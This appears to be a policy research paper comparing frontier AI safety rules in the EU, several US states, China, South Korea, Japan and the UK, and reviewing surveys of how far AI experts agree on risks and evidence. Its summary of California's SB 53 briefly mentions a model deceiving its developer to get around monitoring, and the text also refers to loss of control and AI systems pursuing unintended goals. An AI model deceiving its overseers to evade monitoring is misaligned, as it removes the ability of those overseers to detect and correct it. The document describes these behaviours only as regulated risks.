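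Policy differed roughly as the coalition account would predict. Neuchâtel imposed a ten-year moratorium in 2014, while the UK government offered tax breaks and eased the planning rules. Yet there was very little commercial fracking in either Switzerland or the UK when Cairney and colleagues wrote. The UK government had left much of the power to refuse permission with local councils and the devolved governments, and Lancashire's council had rejected a major application. The dominant British coalition was also fairly cautious. Its members averaged 3.35 on a four-point scale of support for environmental regulation of fracking, against 3.6 for their opponents, although only two of the opponents answered that question.

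Opposing coalitions had prevailed and the laws differed, but the results in practice did not. A comparison of frontier AI rules could face the same problem if companies behave alike under different laws, or differently under similar ones. Treating a country as a single case can also hide differences within it. Timonina (2022) argues that Scotland had its own fracking subsystem, with separate coalitions, which helps to explain why the Scottish Government imposed an indefinite moratorium in 2017 while the UK government still supported the industry.

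### Different public tests of knowledge

Rules might also differ because the public in each country expects a different kind of proof. In *Civic Epistemologies*, Sheila Jasanoff uses the title term for the culturally specific ways publics expect a state to produce, test and use knowledge. As a hypothetical example, people in one country might trust a safety test only after rival experts have attacked it in open court, while people in another might trust it because a respected official body has approved it. The same test, run by the same scientists, could then justify a rule in one country but not in the other.

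In this account, similar groups of experts could prevail in both countries and still have to satisfy different publics, whereas the coalition account requires different groups to win. This also creates a difficulty for Haas, because the members of an epistemic community share validity standards, but a government may have to defend its decision to people who apply other standards.

Jasanoff developed the idea in *Designs on Nature*, a study of biotechnology policy in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Germany. According to her *Citizens at Risk* (2002), genetically modified crops caused little concern in Congress or among the American public, and the United States became the world's leading producer. She describes almost the opposite response in Europe, where the crops generally attracted more opposition than cloning and stem cell research. According to *Regulatory diversity*,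 a review of her book in Issues in Science and Technology, policymakers in each place tried to invoke the authority of science for whichever course they had chosen. Official references to science are therefore weak evidence that science determined the policy.

The contrast supports Jasanoff's claim that similar knowledge can lead to different policies, but it is less clear that differences in how countries test knowledge are the cause. A general American habit of trusting new technology would not explain why stem cells caused a controversy and crops did not. Some other factor, such as religion or the interests of farmers, must have affected which technology people worried about. Jasanoff leaves room for other factors. A synopsis from the bookseller Powell's presents ways of evaluating public knowledge as one of three aspects of politics that help to account for the policy differences. A researcher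 also risks circular reasoning by inferring a country's standards of proof from the policies those standards are meant to explain. Evidence from an unrelated field, such as how the country handles disputes over medicines, would help to avoid this.

Coalitions can also contribute to these differences. Moyson and colleagues note that politics often enters evidence-based policymaking through arguments about what counts as valid evidence. A coalition that cannot openly argue for its values may instead argue for a standard of proof that its opponents cannot meet. The political scientist Maarten Hajer's concept of "discourse coalitions" fits this kind of politics because it defines a coalition more loosely, as a group of people who use the same storyline about a problem, even if they have never coordinated and understand the storyline differently.

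### A policy field only a few years old

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith designed their framework to explain change over a decade or more, but frontier AI policy dates largely from 2023. Researchers cannot yet check whether coalitions have stayed together for ten years or whether learning has slowly changed their secondary beliefs.

Data are scarce, and people may also behave differently in a new field. Ingold, Fischer and Cairney (2017), in *Drivers for Policy Agreement in Nascent Subsystems*, point out that participants are unsure what others believe, so they struggle to tell allies from opponents. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, examined this in three Swiss cases: fracking in Neuchâtel, food waste and antibiotic resistance. They used surveys of 22, 47 and 37 organisations, and grouped the organisations separately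 by their policy core beliefs and by the specific measures they preferred.

The groupings by policy core beliefs and by views on specific measures did not match well. In the fracking case, six green organisations formed a separate group on policy core beliefs. On specific measures, they joined a large majority in favour of restrictions, and four other organisations formed a separate group that opposed a ban. Organisations also did not coordinate mainly with those who shared their beliefs. In the antibiotics case, a small group that opposed market regulation had 24% of the possible coordination ties with the larger group, whose own members had 16% of the possible ties among themselves.

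These results come from one country, and Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues did not survey a long-established subsystem for comparison. Their statistical method also divides organisations into groups whether or not real camps exist, which may account for some of the mismatch. Still, the findings are a reason for caution about sorting AI experts into coalitions by their stated beliefs, since experts may be working with apparent opponents and not with those who seem to be on their side.

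Frontier AI is only partly a new field by their criteria. Several governments have already adopted rules, but the United States has not settled whether the states or the federal government should regulate. It also matters whether AI policy becomes its own subsystem or part of an older one, because Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues expect older coalitions to carry over if an existing subsystem absorbs a new issue. If AI policy became part of technology regulation or national security, for example, researchers would have decades of earlier conflict to study.

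### What each account predicts

Both accounts are flexible enough to explain almost any result after the fact. *The advocacy coalition framework* (2018), a critical chapter with the same title as Weible and Nohrstedt's, argues that the framework is largely descriptive and that most of its hypotheses are relatively trivial, with little empirical confirmation. Dunlop found that researchers seldom apply Haas's full definition, which suggests a similar weakness in the other account. It therefore helps to state each account's predictions in advance.

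The two theories share some predictions. Haas thinks a crisis often makes officials seek advice, and Sabatier and Weible think a shock can bring a different coalition to power, so a new law soon after a crisis fits both. A better test is whether the law followed a change in the evidence or a change in who held office. Similar technical details are also ambiguous, because experts may have agreed on them or rival coalitions may have cared too little to fight over them. The aims of a law and the harms it covers are more informative, since an expert community with a shared policy aim should make these more similar across countries, while coalitions are most likely to fight over them.

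The table applies these expectations to rules in several countries. The column for the coalition account is based on the assumption that different coalitions win in different countries. Without that assumption, the account is compatible with similar rules.

| | Epistemic-community account | Coalition account |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Experts in different countries agree on causes and on what counts as good evidence before governments adopt similar rules. | Experts divide according to their policy core beliefs and interpret the same evidence differently. |
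| Timing | Rules become more alike after experts agree and officials take their advice. | Rules change after a shock, an election or a stalemate alters the balance of power, even if the evidence is the same. |
| Who carries ideas | Recognised experts who advise several governments, and officials they have persuaded. | Alliances of officials, firms, campaigners and experts within each jurisdiction. |
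| Which parts of a rule match | The parts on which experts agree, including the harms covered if the experts share a policy aim. | Details that neither side cares much about; aims and the harms covered differ. |
| What would count against it | Rules become more alike while experts remain divided, or experts agree and advise several governments whose rules still move apart. | Opposing coalitions win in two countries and adopt the same aims, or a secure coalition gives up a policy core belief because of new evidence alone. |

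## How alike national frontier AI rules are

Both accounts predict which parts of a rule will match across countries, so testing them requires a measure of similarity. For frontier AI, the result depends heavily on the measure. The European Union's and California's rules look alike when their duties are counted, but the contents of those duties mostly differ.

### Similarity and convergence

In *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (1991), Colin Bennett treats convergence as a process in which policies grow more alike over time. He distinguishes convergence in policy goals, the content of laws, the instruments used to carry them out, outcomes, and the style in which governments make decisions. For example, two governments might both want to keep terrorists from using AI to design a pathogen, but one might license developers while the other asks them to publish a plan.

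Katharina Holzinger and Christoph Knill (2005), in *Causes and Conditions of Cross-National Policy Convergence*, define convergence as an increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy, such as its objectives, instruments or settings, across a given set of jurisdictions over a given period. In California's law, preventing catastrophic harm is an objective, the safety framework is an instrument, and the threshold of 10^26 training operations is a setting. A claim of convergence is incomplete without a characteristic, a set of jurisdictions and a starting date.

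Holzinger and Knill also separate the direction of change from its degree. Governments can make their rules more alike by tightening the lax ones or by loosening the strict ones. What governments adopt may also differ from what happens as a result, as with fracking in Britain and Switzerland. Frontier AI laws are too new to compare their results with much confidence, so for now the comparison has to rest on their texts.

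### Nine frameworks, mostly American

The broadest comparison of provisions, by CSIS, covers nine frontier AI texts up to June 2026. All nine call on developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted or summarised version of it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. Eight also include security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs) from theft. Seven protect whistleblowers.

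The texts differ on who has duties, which models count, which risks developers must look for and how bad an outcome must be to count. The EU applies some basic duties, such as technical documentation, starting at 10^23 training operations, and heavier safety duties starting at 10^25. Most of the American bills start at 10^26. All of the American bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. SB 53 added loss of control, and Massachusetts, Illinois and New York followed. The European definition of a serious incident includes violations of fundamental rights, serious damage to the environment and disruption of critical infrastructure.

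According to CSIS, national rules converge on how to govern a model but diverge on what to govern. In Holzinger and Knill's terms, the instruments are alike, while the settings and some objectives differ. The comparison mostly shows similarity at one date, though, rather than convergence over time.

The CSIS comparison also covers little outside the United States. Six of its nine texts are US state bills, of which California's SB 1047 was vetoed and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills had not passed. Two others are a proposal by Anthropic and the voluntary pledge that companies signed in connection with the Seoul summit. The only text from a government outside the United States is the safety chapter of the European Code. Of the 36 possible pairs of texts, 15 consist of two state bills, and only six consist of a state bill and the European Code. CSIS calls the four common duties an "emerging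 global baseline", but its sample contains no British, Chinese, South Korean or Japanese regime.

The sample is better evidence of convergence among American states, because CSIS also followed the bills through successive drafts. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing, as well as some cheaper models derived from larger ones. It would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, and at one stage the bill required outside evaluation. The final version dropped all of these provisions and adopted California's criteria of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue.

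Governor Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes them as aligning the Act with California's law. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the earlier article with a new one. The amending text's statement that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care is the same as the one in SB 53, except that it has "and" where California has "but".

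Most, but not all, of these changes made New York's law less demanding. The earlier version set the threshold for a catastrophic incident at 100 casualties, and the new one sets it at 50, according to CSIS. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) still lists New York's thresholds as 100 people and $100 million in computing costs, which match the repealed version.

### What the three state laws require

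The CSIS comparison needs other corrections besides the starting date of SB 53, and a few affect how similar the laws look. CSIS says the American bills require more than 50 to 100 deaths "and" more than $1 billion in damage. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws, has "or" between the two thresholds, as does a California State Assembly committee analysis. The statute also counts serious injuries, not just deaths.

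The difference matters for cyberattacks. Suppose a model with no human supervision shuts down a port's computers and causes $3 billion in property damage without hurting anyone. This falls within the definition of a catastrophic risk with "or", but would not with "and". A fall in share prices would not count, because the statute excludes lost equity value. California's definition is still much narrower than the EU's, but by less than CSIS suggests.

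SB 53 also covers more developers than the comparison implies. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The company also may not punish safety staff who report a serious danger. Only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must also write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of their risk assessments, and only they face civil penalties.

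Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or its developer loses control of it. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The engrossed bill copies its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from California's SB 53 and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. But Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. CSIS lists 15 days for both states. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty in Illinois at $1 million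 for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The main addition is that large developers must arrange a yearly independent audit from January 2028. The duty to write a framework also starts then, although other parts of the Act apply from January 2027. Under the text from the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has complied, how good its internal controls are and what it should improve. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report.

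The audit Illinois requires checks whether a company has met its obligations, including the promises in its own framework. The auditor does not have to test the model, and a company could pass with a weak framework if it followed it. CSIS discusses this requirement together with proposals for outside experts to evaluate models, and the two are easy to confuse because both involve a third party. The European Code requires outside evaluation of models, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. A table with a row for "third-party assessment" would show Illinois and the EU as agreeing, even though they require different kinds of assessment.

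The three states have become more alike in the harms and models they cover, while Illinois has moved away from the other two on how to check compliance. This difference may matter for any future federal law. California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Under the Illinois text, a federal rule can be a substitute only if it also requires independent audits.

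### Federal policy, Britain and Asia

The regimes missing from the CSIS table differ first in whether they place any duties on frontier developers. A duty is binding if the law lets an authority order a company to comply or punish it for refusing, and voluntary if the company can decline to take part. Some governments have neither for frontier models, though they may regulate AI in other ways.

The US federal government has voluntary arrangements, including early access to models under Executive Order 14409. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The government has also used compulsory powers. According to CSIS, it issued an export-control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The directive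 restricts who may use the models but does not require Anthropic to manage their risks.

Congress might make the federal position more like that of the states. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, has the same main elements as the state laws. It would also prevent states from regulating AI development for three years, so similarity among the states would come partly from federal law replacing their rules.

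The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier AI. The government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, left the technology to existing regulators, guided by general principles such as safety and fairness. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but developers take part voluntarily. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation for the most powerful models, but no such law has followed.

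China has binding rules, though they mainly concern services. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public is responsible for the content the service produces. If the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out security requirements for these services. The risks it lists include discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and content that violates "core socialist values". The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that needs a regulator's approval has good reason to follow it.

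The Chinese document closest in subject to the Western rules is *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released in September 2025. It covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to develop nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Despite its title, it is government guidance about risks, not a plan that each developer has to write. Chinese companies can still commit voluntarily to writing such a plan, as Zhipu AI did by signing the Seoul pledge.

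South Korea has a binding law with a compute threshold, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires companies whose AI systems exceed the threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The Act also regulates "high-impact" uses of AI, such as in health care, which makes its overall structure more like the EU's. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of only up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

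Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies* (2025) mainly encourages the technology. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance. The act has no fines and no separate duties for developers of the most capable models.

| Jurisdiction | Safety duties for frontier developers | What the rules cover | Start |
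|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding, with details in a voluntary Code | Models above 10^25 operations, and others the Commission designates | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California | Binding | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 |
| New York | Binding | Same thresholds as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Binding, with a yearly audit | Same thresholds as California | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
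| US federal government | Voluntary | Models that developers offer for testing | Executive order of June 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | Models that developers offer for testing | Institute founded in 2023 |
| China | None specific to frontier models; binding duties for public services | Generative AI services for the Chinese public | August 2023 |
| South Korea | Binding | Systems above 10^26 operations | January 2026 |
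| Japan | None specific to frontier models | AI in general | 2025 |

The rules look much less alike in the larger sample. Of the six regimes above state level, only the EU and South Korea use a compute threshold to determine which developers have binding safety duties. South Korea clearly has two of the four duties that CSIS found throughout its sample, risk assessment and mitigation. It also requires a system for monitoring incidents, which covers part of what a safety framework does, but developers don't have to publish a framework. The baseline of four duties describes the EU and three American states well and South Korea partly. In Britain and at the federal level in the United States, it describes what some companies have agreed to do.

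### The EU and California on twelve features

The table compares twelve features of the EU and California rules to show how much the choice of measure can change how alike they appear. It lists whether both have each feature and whether the content is broadly the same. The European column combines the AI Act, the Code (for companies that sign it), and the EU's general law on whistleblowers.

| Feature | European Union | California | Both have it? | Same content? |
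|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | Yes | No |
| Power to add smaller models | The Commission may designate them | None without a new law | No | No |
| Safety framework | Risk tiers and matching safeguards | Capability thresholds and matching safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Publication of the framework | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The full text, with redactions | Yes | No |
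| Risk assessment | Required | Required through the framework | Yes | Yes |
| Risk mitigation | Required | Required through the framework | Yes | Yes |
| Listed risks | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, plus others to consider | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and serious crimes | Yes | No |
| Security of model weights | Required | Required through the framework | Yes | Yes |
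| Incident reporting | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Workers in general | Staff responsible for safety risks | Yes | No |
| Outside evaluation of models | Required, with exceptions | Developers only disclose how far they used it | No | No |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | Yes | No |

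The EU and California match on 10 of 12 features (83%) under the first question and on 4 (33%) under the second. Both figures are correct, and either could support a claim about how similar the rules are.

Some of the judgements are open to dispute. The framework is compulsory in California but part of a voluntary Code in the EU. EU law requires developers to evaluate their models, while California requires them to describe and follow a method they choose. A stricter coder might count neither as a match, which would leave only 2 matches out of 12.

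Rules marked "no" in the last column can still have a good deal in common. The two lists of risks that developers must address contain five items between them (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation and serious crimes by a model), and three of the five are on both lists. The fines, also marked "no", differ more. For a company with $2 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be $60 million, 60 times California's maximum for one violation, and above that size the gap grows with turnover.

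The score also depends on which features are compared. Adding three that only one side has, such as California's revenue test, its minimum level of harm and the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn, would lower the first score to 10 out of 15, or 67%. Adding three that neither side has, such as a licence to train a model, a compulsory shutdown switch and duties for the operators of computing clusters, would instead raise it to 13 out of 15, or 87%. The list of rules that two governments have both not adopted is endless, so counting shared absences can make any two regimes look alike. A shared absence is some evidence of similarity when a government has considered the measure and rejected it, as California did with the shutdown switch in SB 1047.

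Whether the two regimes have converged also depends on whether features that both lack count as matches. If they do, the EU and California matched on all 12 features in 2022, when neither had frontier rules. They matched on at most 5 when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, because it contained at least 7 of the 12 and California still had no frontier law. They now match on 10, which makes them more alike than in 2024 but less alike than in 2022. It seems more sensible to leave out features that neither side had. On that measure, there was nothing to compare in 2022, and the rules have become more alike since California legislated. But much of that change came from California passing a frontier law at all, and matching on content has increased much less.

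Equal weighting is another weakness, since it gives a reporting deadline the same importance as the list of risks. The listed risks and definitions of harm probably deserve more weight when testing the two accounts of expertise, because they show what each government is trying to prevent. The EU and California both cover a shared core of extreme risks but disagree about whether the law should reach much beyond it.

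### Shared words and different objects

Extending a table like this to China would raise another problem, because two governments may use the same word for different activities. Two studies have examined this by comparing the language of official documents.

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, analysed 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They collected the documents in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages from these documents by the risk or type of policy discussed, then rated the overlap between the two countries. Overlap was strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if it agreed in part but with important differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings.

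The overlap was greater on risks than on policies. The study found strong overlap on the need for AI systems to be reliable and transparent to users, and moderate overlap on bias, weak cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities. Privacy was the only major risk with weak overlap. On policies, the two countries agreed strongly on consulting a range of interested groups and using AI to improve safety. Evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, had moderate overlap. Risk assessment and information disclosure had weak overlap, although CSIS found similar duties in every text in its mainly American sample.

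Countries can share a concern about chemical weapons but mean different things by it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked research institute, included hazardous chemicals in its AI safety tests under "content security", a category that also covered gambling and pornography. The Biden administration, in its executive order, asked how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A Chinese evaluator might therefore check whether a model produces a forbidden answer, while an American one would check whether the answer makes a weapon easier to build. The Chinese standards body TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft safety standard, but removed the reference from a later draft.

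The American half of the study is now dated. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from the Biden order, which President Trump has since rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also left out state laws. Two researchers classified each overlap independently and settled disagreements by discussion, but the study has no formal measure of how often they agreed. The categories are therefore useful for seeing where the two governments differed in early 2024, but they are a poor basis for ranking today's rules.

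Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the EU, the United States and China use words such as "safety" and "risk" for fundamentally different things, and that this "structural incommensurability" is a deeper obstacle to coordination than a disagreement over values. On their account, the EU governs AI as a product that needs certification, the United States as a system whose performance engineers can improve, and China as part of society's infrastructure, which the state has to keep stable.

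Their evidence is a semantic network, a map of which terms occur near one another. They moved a window of 15 words through official texts from 2023 to 2025 and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To find the terms most closely associated with "safety", they used normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two terms *x* and *y*, where *p* is the share of windows in which something appears, it is

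NPMI = log[*p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))] ÷ −log *p*(*x*,*y*).

The score is 0 if the terms occur together only as often as chance would suggest, and 1 if they always occur together. In the Chinese texts, 128 of the 135 windows containing "stability" also contained *anquan*, which means both safety and security. The score was still only 0.242, because *anquan* appeared in so many windows that it would often occur with "stability" by chance.

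That was nonetheless the highest score for any term near *anquan*. The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU texts (0.517) and "robustness" in the American texts (0.383). Guo and Zhang also measured which terms had the strongest links to other well-connected terms, and treated these as signs of how each government puts its policy into practice. The top terms were "conformity assessment" in the EU, "education" in the United States and "generated content" in China.

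The European and Chinese results fit what the laws contain, but the American result is much weaker. If the window moves one word at a time, a single mention of a term falls within 15 windows, and "robustness" appears in 15 windows in the American texts. The main evidence that Americans treat safety as an engineering property may therefore come from a single mention. By comparison, "health" appears in 975 European windows, 715 of which also contain "safety".

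The study also concerns AI policy in general. Conformity assessment belongs to the EU's rules for high-risk systems, not to its rules for frontier models. The main American text the study names is the Biden order, and the study does not cover state laws such as SB 53. The frontier rules of the EU and California both apply to general-purpose models, use training compute to identify them, and place the main duties on the developer. It is therefore hard to argue that these two sets of rules are incommensurable, even if the wider AI policies of the EU and California are.

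It is more convincing for China, whose binding rules apply to a service and the content it gives the public. Even there, Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may differ from what officials do. A coder who asked only whether a jurisdiction requires a safety assessment would enter "yes" for both China and the EU. To compare the two assessments, the coder would also need to know what the assessors test and what result would make them reject a model.

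## Whether AI experts agree on what counts as evidence

The epistemic-community account predicts similar AI rules only if AI experts share values, causal beliefs, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Belfield argued in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) that they do. Later research suggests that a smaller group comes closer to sharing all four, and that AI experts in general agree more about what to study than about how large the risks are.

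### One community or several

Belfield defines the AI community broadly, to include researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers, mostly in the United States and Europe. He says it has a "strong set of shared causal beliefs and notions of validity" as well as common policy projects. His evidence is a series of campaigns from 2013 to 2019. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter on weapons that select and kill targets by themselves, and more than 8,000 people signed another calling for safe and beneficial AI. Google announced that it would not renew Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, after 3,000 of its employees protested against it.

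These campaigns show that many people in AI could agree on an aim, but not that they agreed on the reasons. One person might oppose autonomous weapons because they could malfunction, and another because they believe no machine should decide to kill. Belfield does not measure causal beliefs or validity standards, and Haas would treat the campaigners as a separate kind of group. Belfield also reports that other researchers doubted whether the community was coherent enough on military AI to match the influence of the arms control experts Adler studied.

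In a 2024 study in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues found closer agreement in a narrower group, which they call the "AI safety epistemic community". Its members draw on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (the view that the far future matters a great deal morally) and the study of existential risk. They meet and learn from one another through web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. According to Princeton CITP, the university research centre where Ahmed worked with her co-authors, the study describes a culture that fuses "moral convictions and knowledge claims".

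Ahmed and colleagues use a looser definition than Haas's, requiring only shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. The group they describe probably meets it, but people outside the group may not accept its methods. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. A biologist or regulator who expects peer review might give little weight to a forum post or a winning competition entry.

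The epistemic-community account is hard to apply to AI experts. The broad AI community can speak for the field but may not share standards of evidence. Members of the safety community have more standards in common, but they represent only part of the field.

### Which harms matter and who should act

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest definition of the field, which counts a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Almost any AI expert could share that aim. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their own work. The definition also does not settle which harms should take priority.

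Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries to find out how experts rank 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all three. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

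On one question, each expert chose, from 24 risks, the three that most concerned them for the next five years. The most common choice, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists, so the leading concern was only about twice as common as it would have been by chance.

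The experts agreed more about who should act. On most risks, the median expert rated the responsibility of both general-purpose AI developers and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) at 4 or 5 out of 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of experts chose the median score and at least 90% were within one point of it. Consensus was much more common at the ends of the scale than in the middle. When experts rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met the standard, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

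Experts who hold governments responsible may still want different laws. Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm would remain if governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it, but not which measures would work or what they would cost. They left the quoted phrase vague, so each expert may have imagined different policies.

The project's public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, nonetheless attributes to the experts the view that voluntary action by developers needs rules and enforcement. That conclusion comes mainly from the research team's own argument that competition discourages companies from being careful. It may well be right, but the survey does not show that the 272 experts share it.

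### How large the risks are

The survey also asked experts to spread 100 points across five levels of harm for each risk. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. On average, experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody took further measures against AI risks. The figure for weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0%.

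These averages do not show a consensus. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and that they disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how precisely the survey measured the average and gives little information about how much individual answers varied. An average of 21% could come from a panel in which everyone answers 21%, or from one in which half answer 2% and half answer 40%.

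This difference could change whether a government should adopt a safety rule. In the earlier example of two states, the rule was worth adopting above a yearly risk of 0.8% in one state and 6% in the other. If the first half of the panel is right, the risk is 2% over five years, or about 0.4% a year, and neither state should adopt the rule. If the second half is right, the risk is 40% over five years, or about 9.7% a year, and both should.

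The panel may also be more worried than experts in general. Of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey, and others nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that volunteers for such surveys may be unusually concerned, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Since 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, the survey is also weak evidence of whether experts in China, South Korea and Japan agree with the panel.

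### Why experts disagree about the risks

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the reasons behind such disagreements in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews many AI researchers and executives. They used several AI language models to break each guest's argument into premises and classify each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. On existential risk, they compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions, each with an optimistic conclusion from one speaker and a pessimistic one from another. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82.0% of the pairs.

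They then looked for the roots of each disagreement, which are conflicts between premises that do not depend on any other conflict. On average, 40.1% of the roots were conflicts over causal beliefs, 25.7% over forecasts, 19.0% over current facts and 11.1% over values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually enough for safeguards to keep up, while Yampolskiy expects systems to eventually modify themselves and thinks people would have no second chance after a failure.

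If these guests are typical, AI experts fail Haas's test on causal beliefs more clearly than on values. Arguments about jobs were similar, with forecasts making up 47.8% of the roots and values 6.7%. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of disagreements, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Values may also matter more in arguments about some harms that the EU lists and California does not, such as manipulation, because people have to decide what counts as manipulation before they can measure it.

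Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and most of the paired speakers never debated each other. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but extracting an argument is easier than deciding why two arguments conflict.

The classification also has no category for validity standards. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to risks from which nobody could recover. Koçak and colleagues classify this disagreement as factual, but it is largely about whether past technologies are good evidence about AI. Their categories could therefore hide some disagreements about evidence.

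### What experts have agreed on in writing

Despite these differences, AI experts have written several long documents together. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and more than 100 experts contributed. The UK government commissioned it, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

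Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say of their own project, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and that the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. The panel advised Bengio and gave only technical feedback. Neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. A country's nomination therefore does not show that its nominee or its government agreed with every finding. The United States reportedly commented on a draft but declined to sign the final version.

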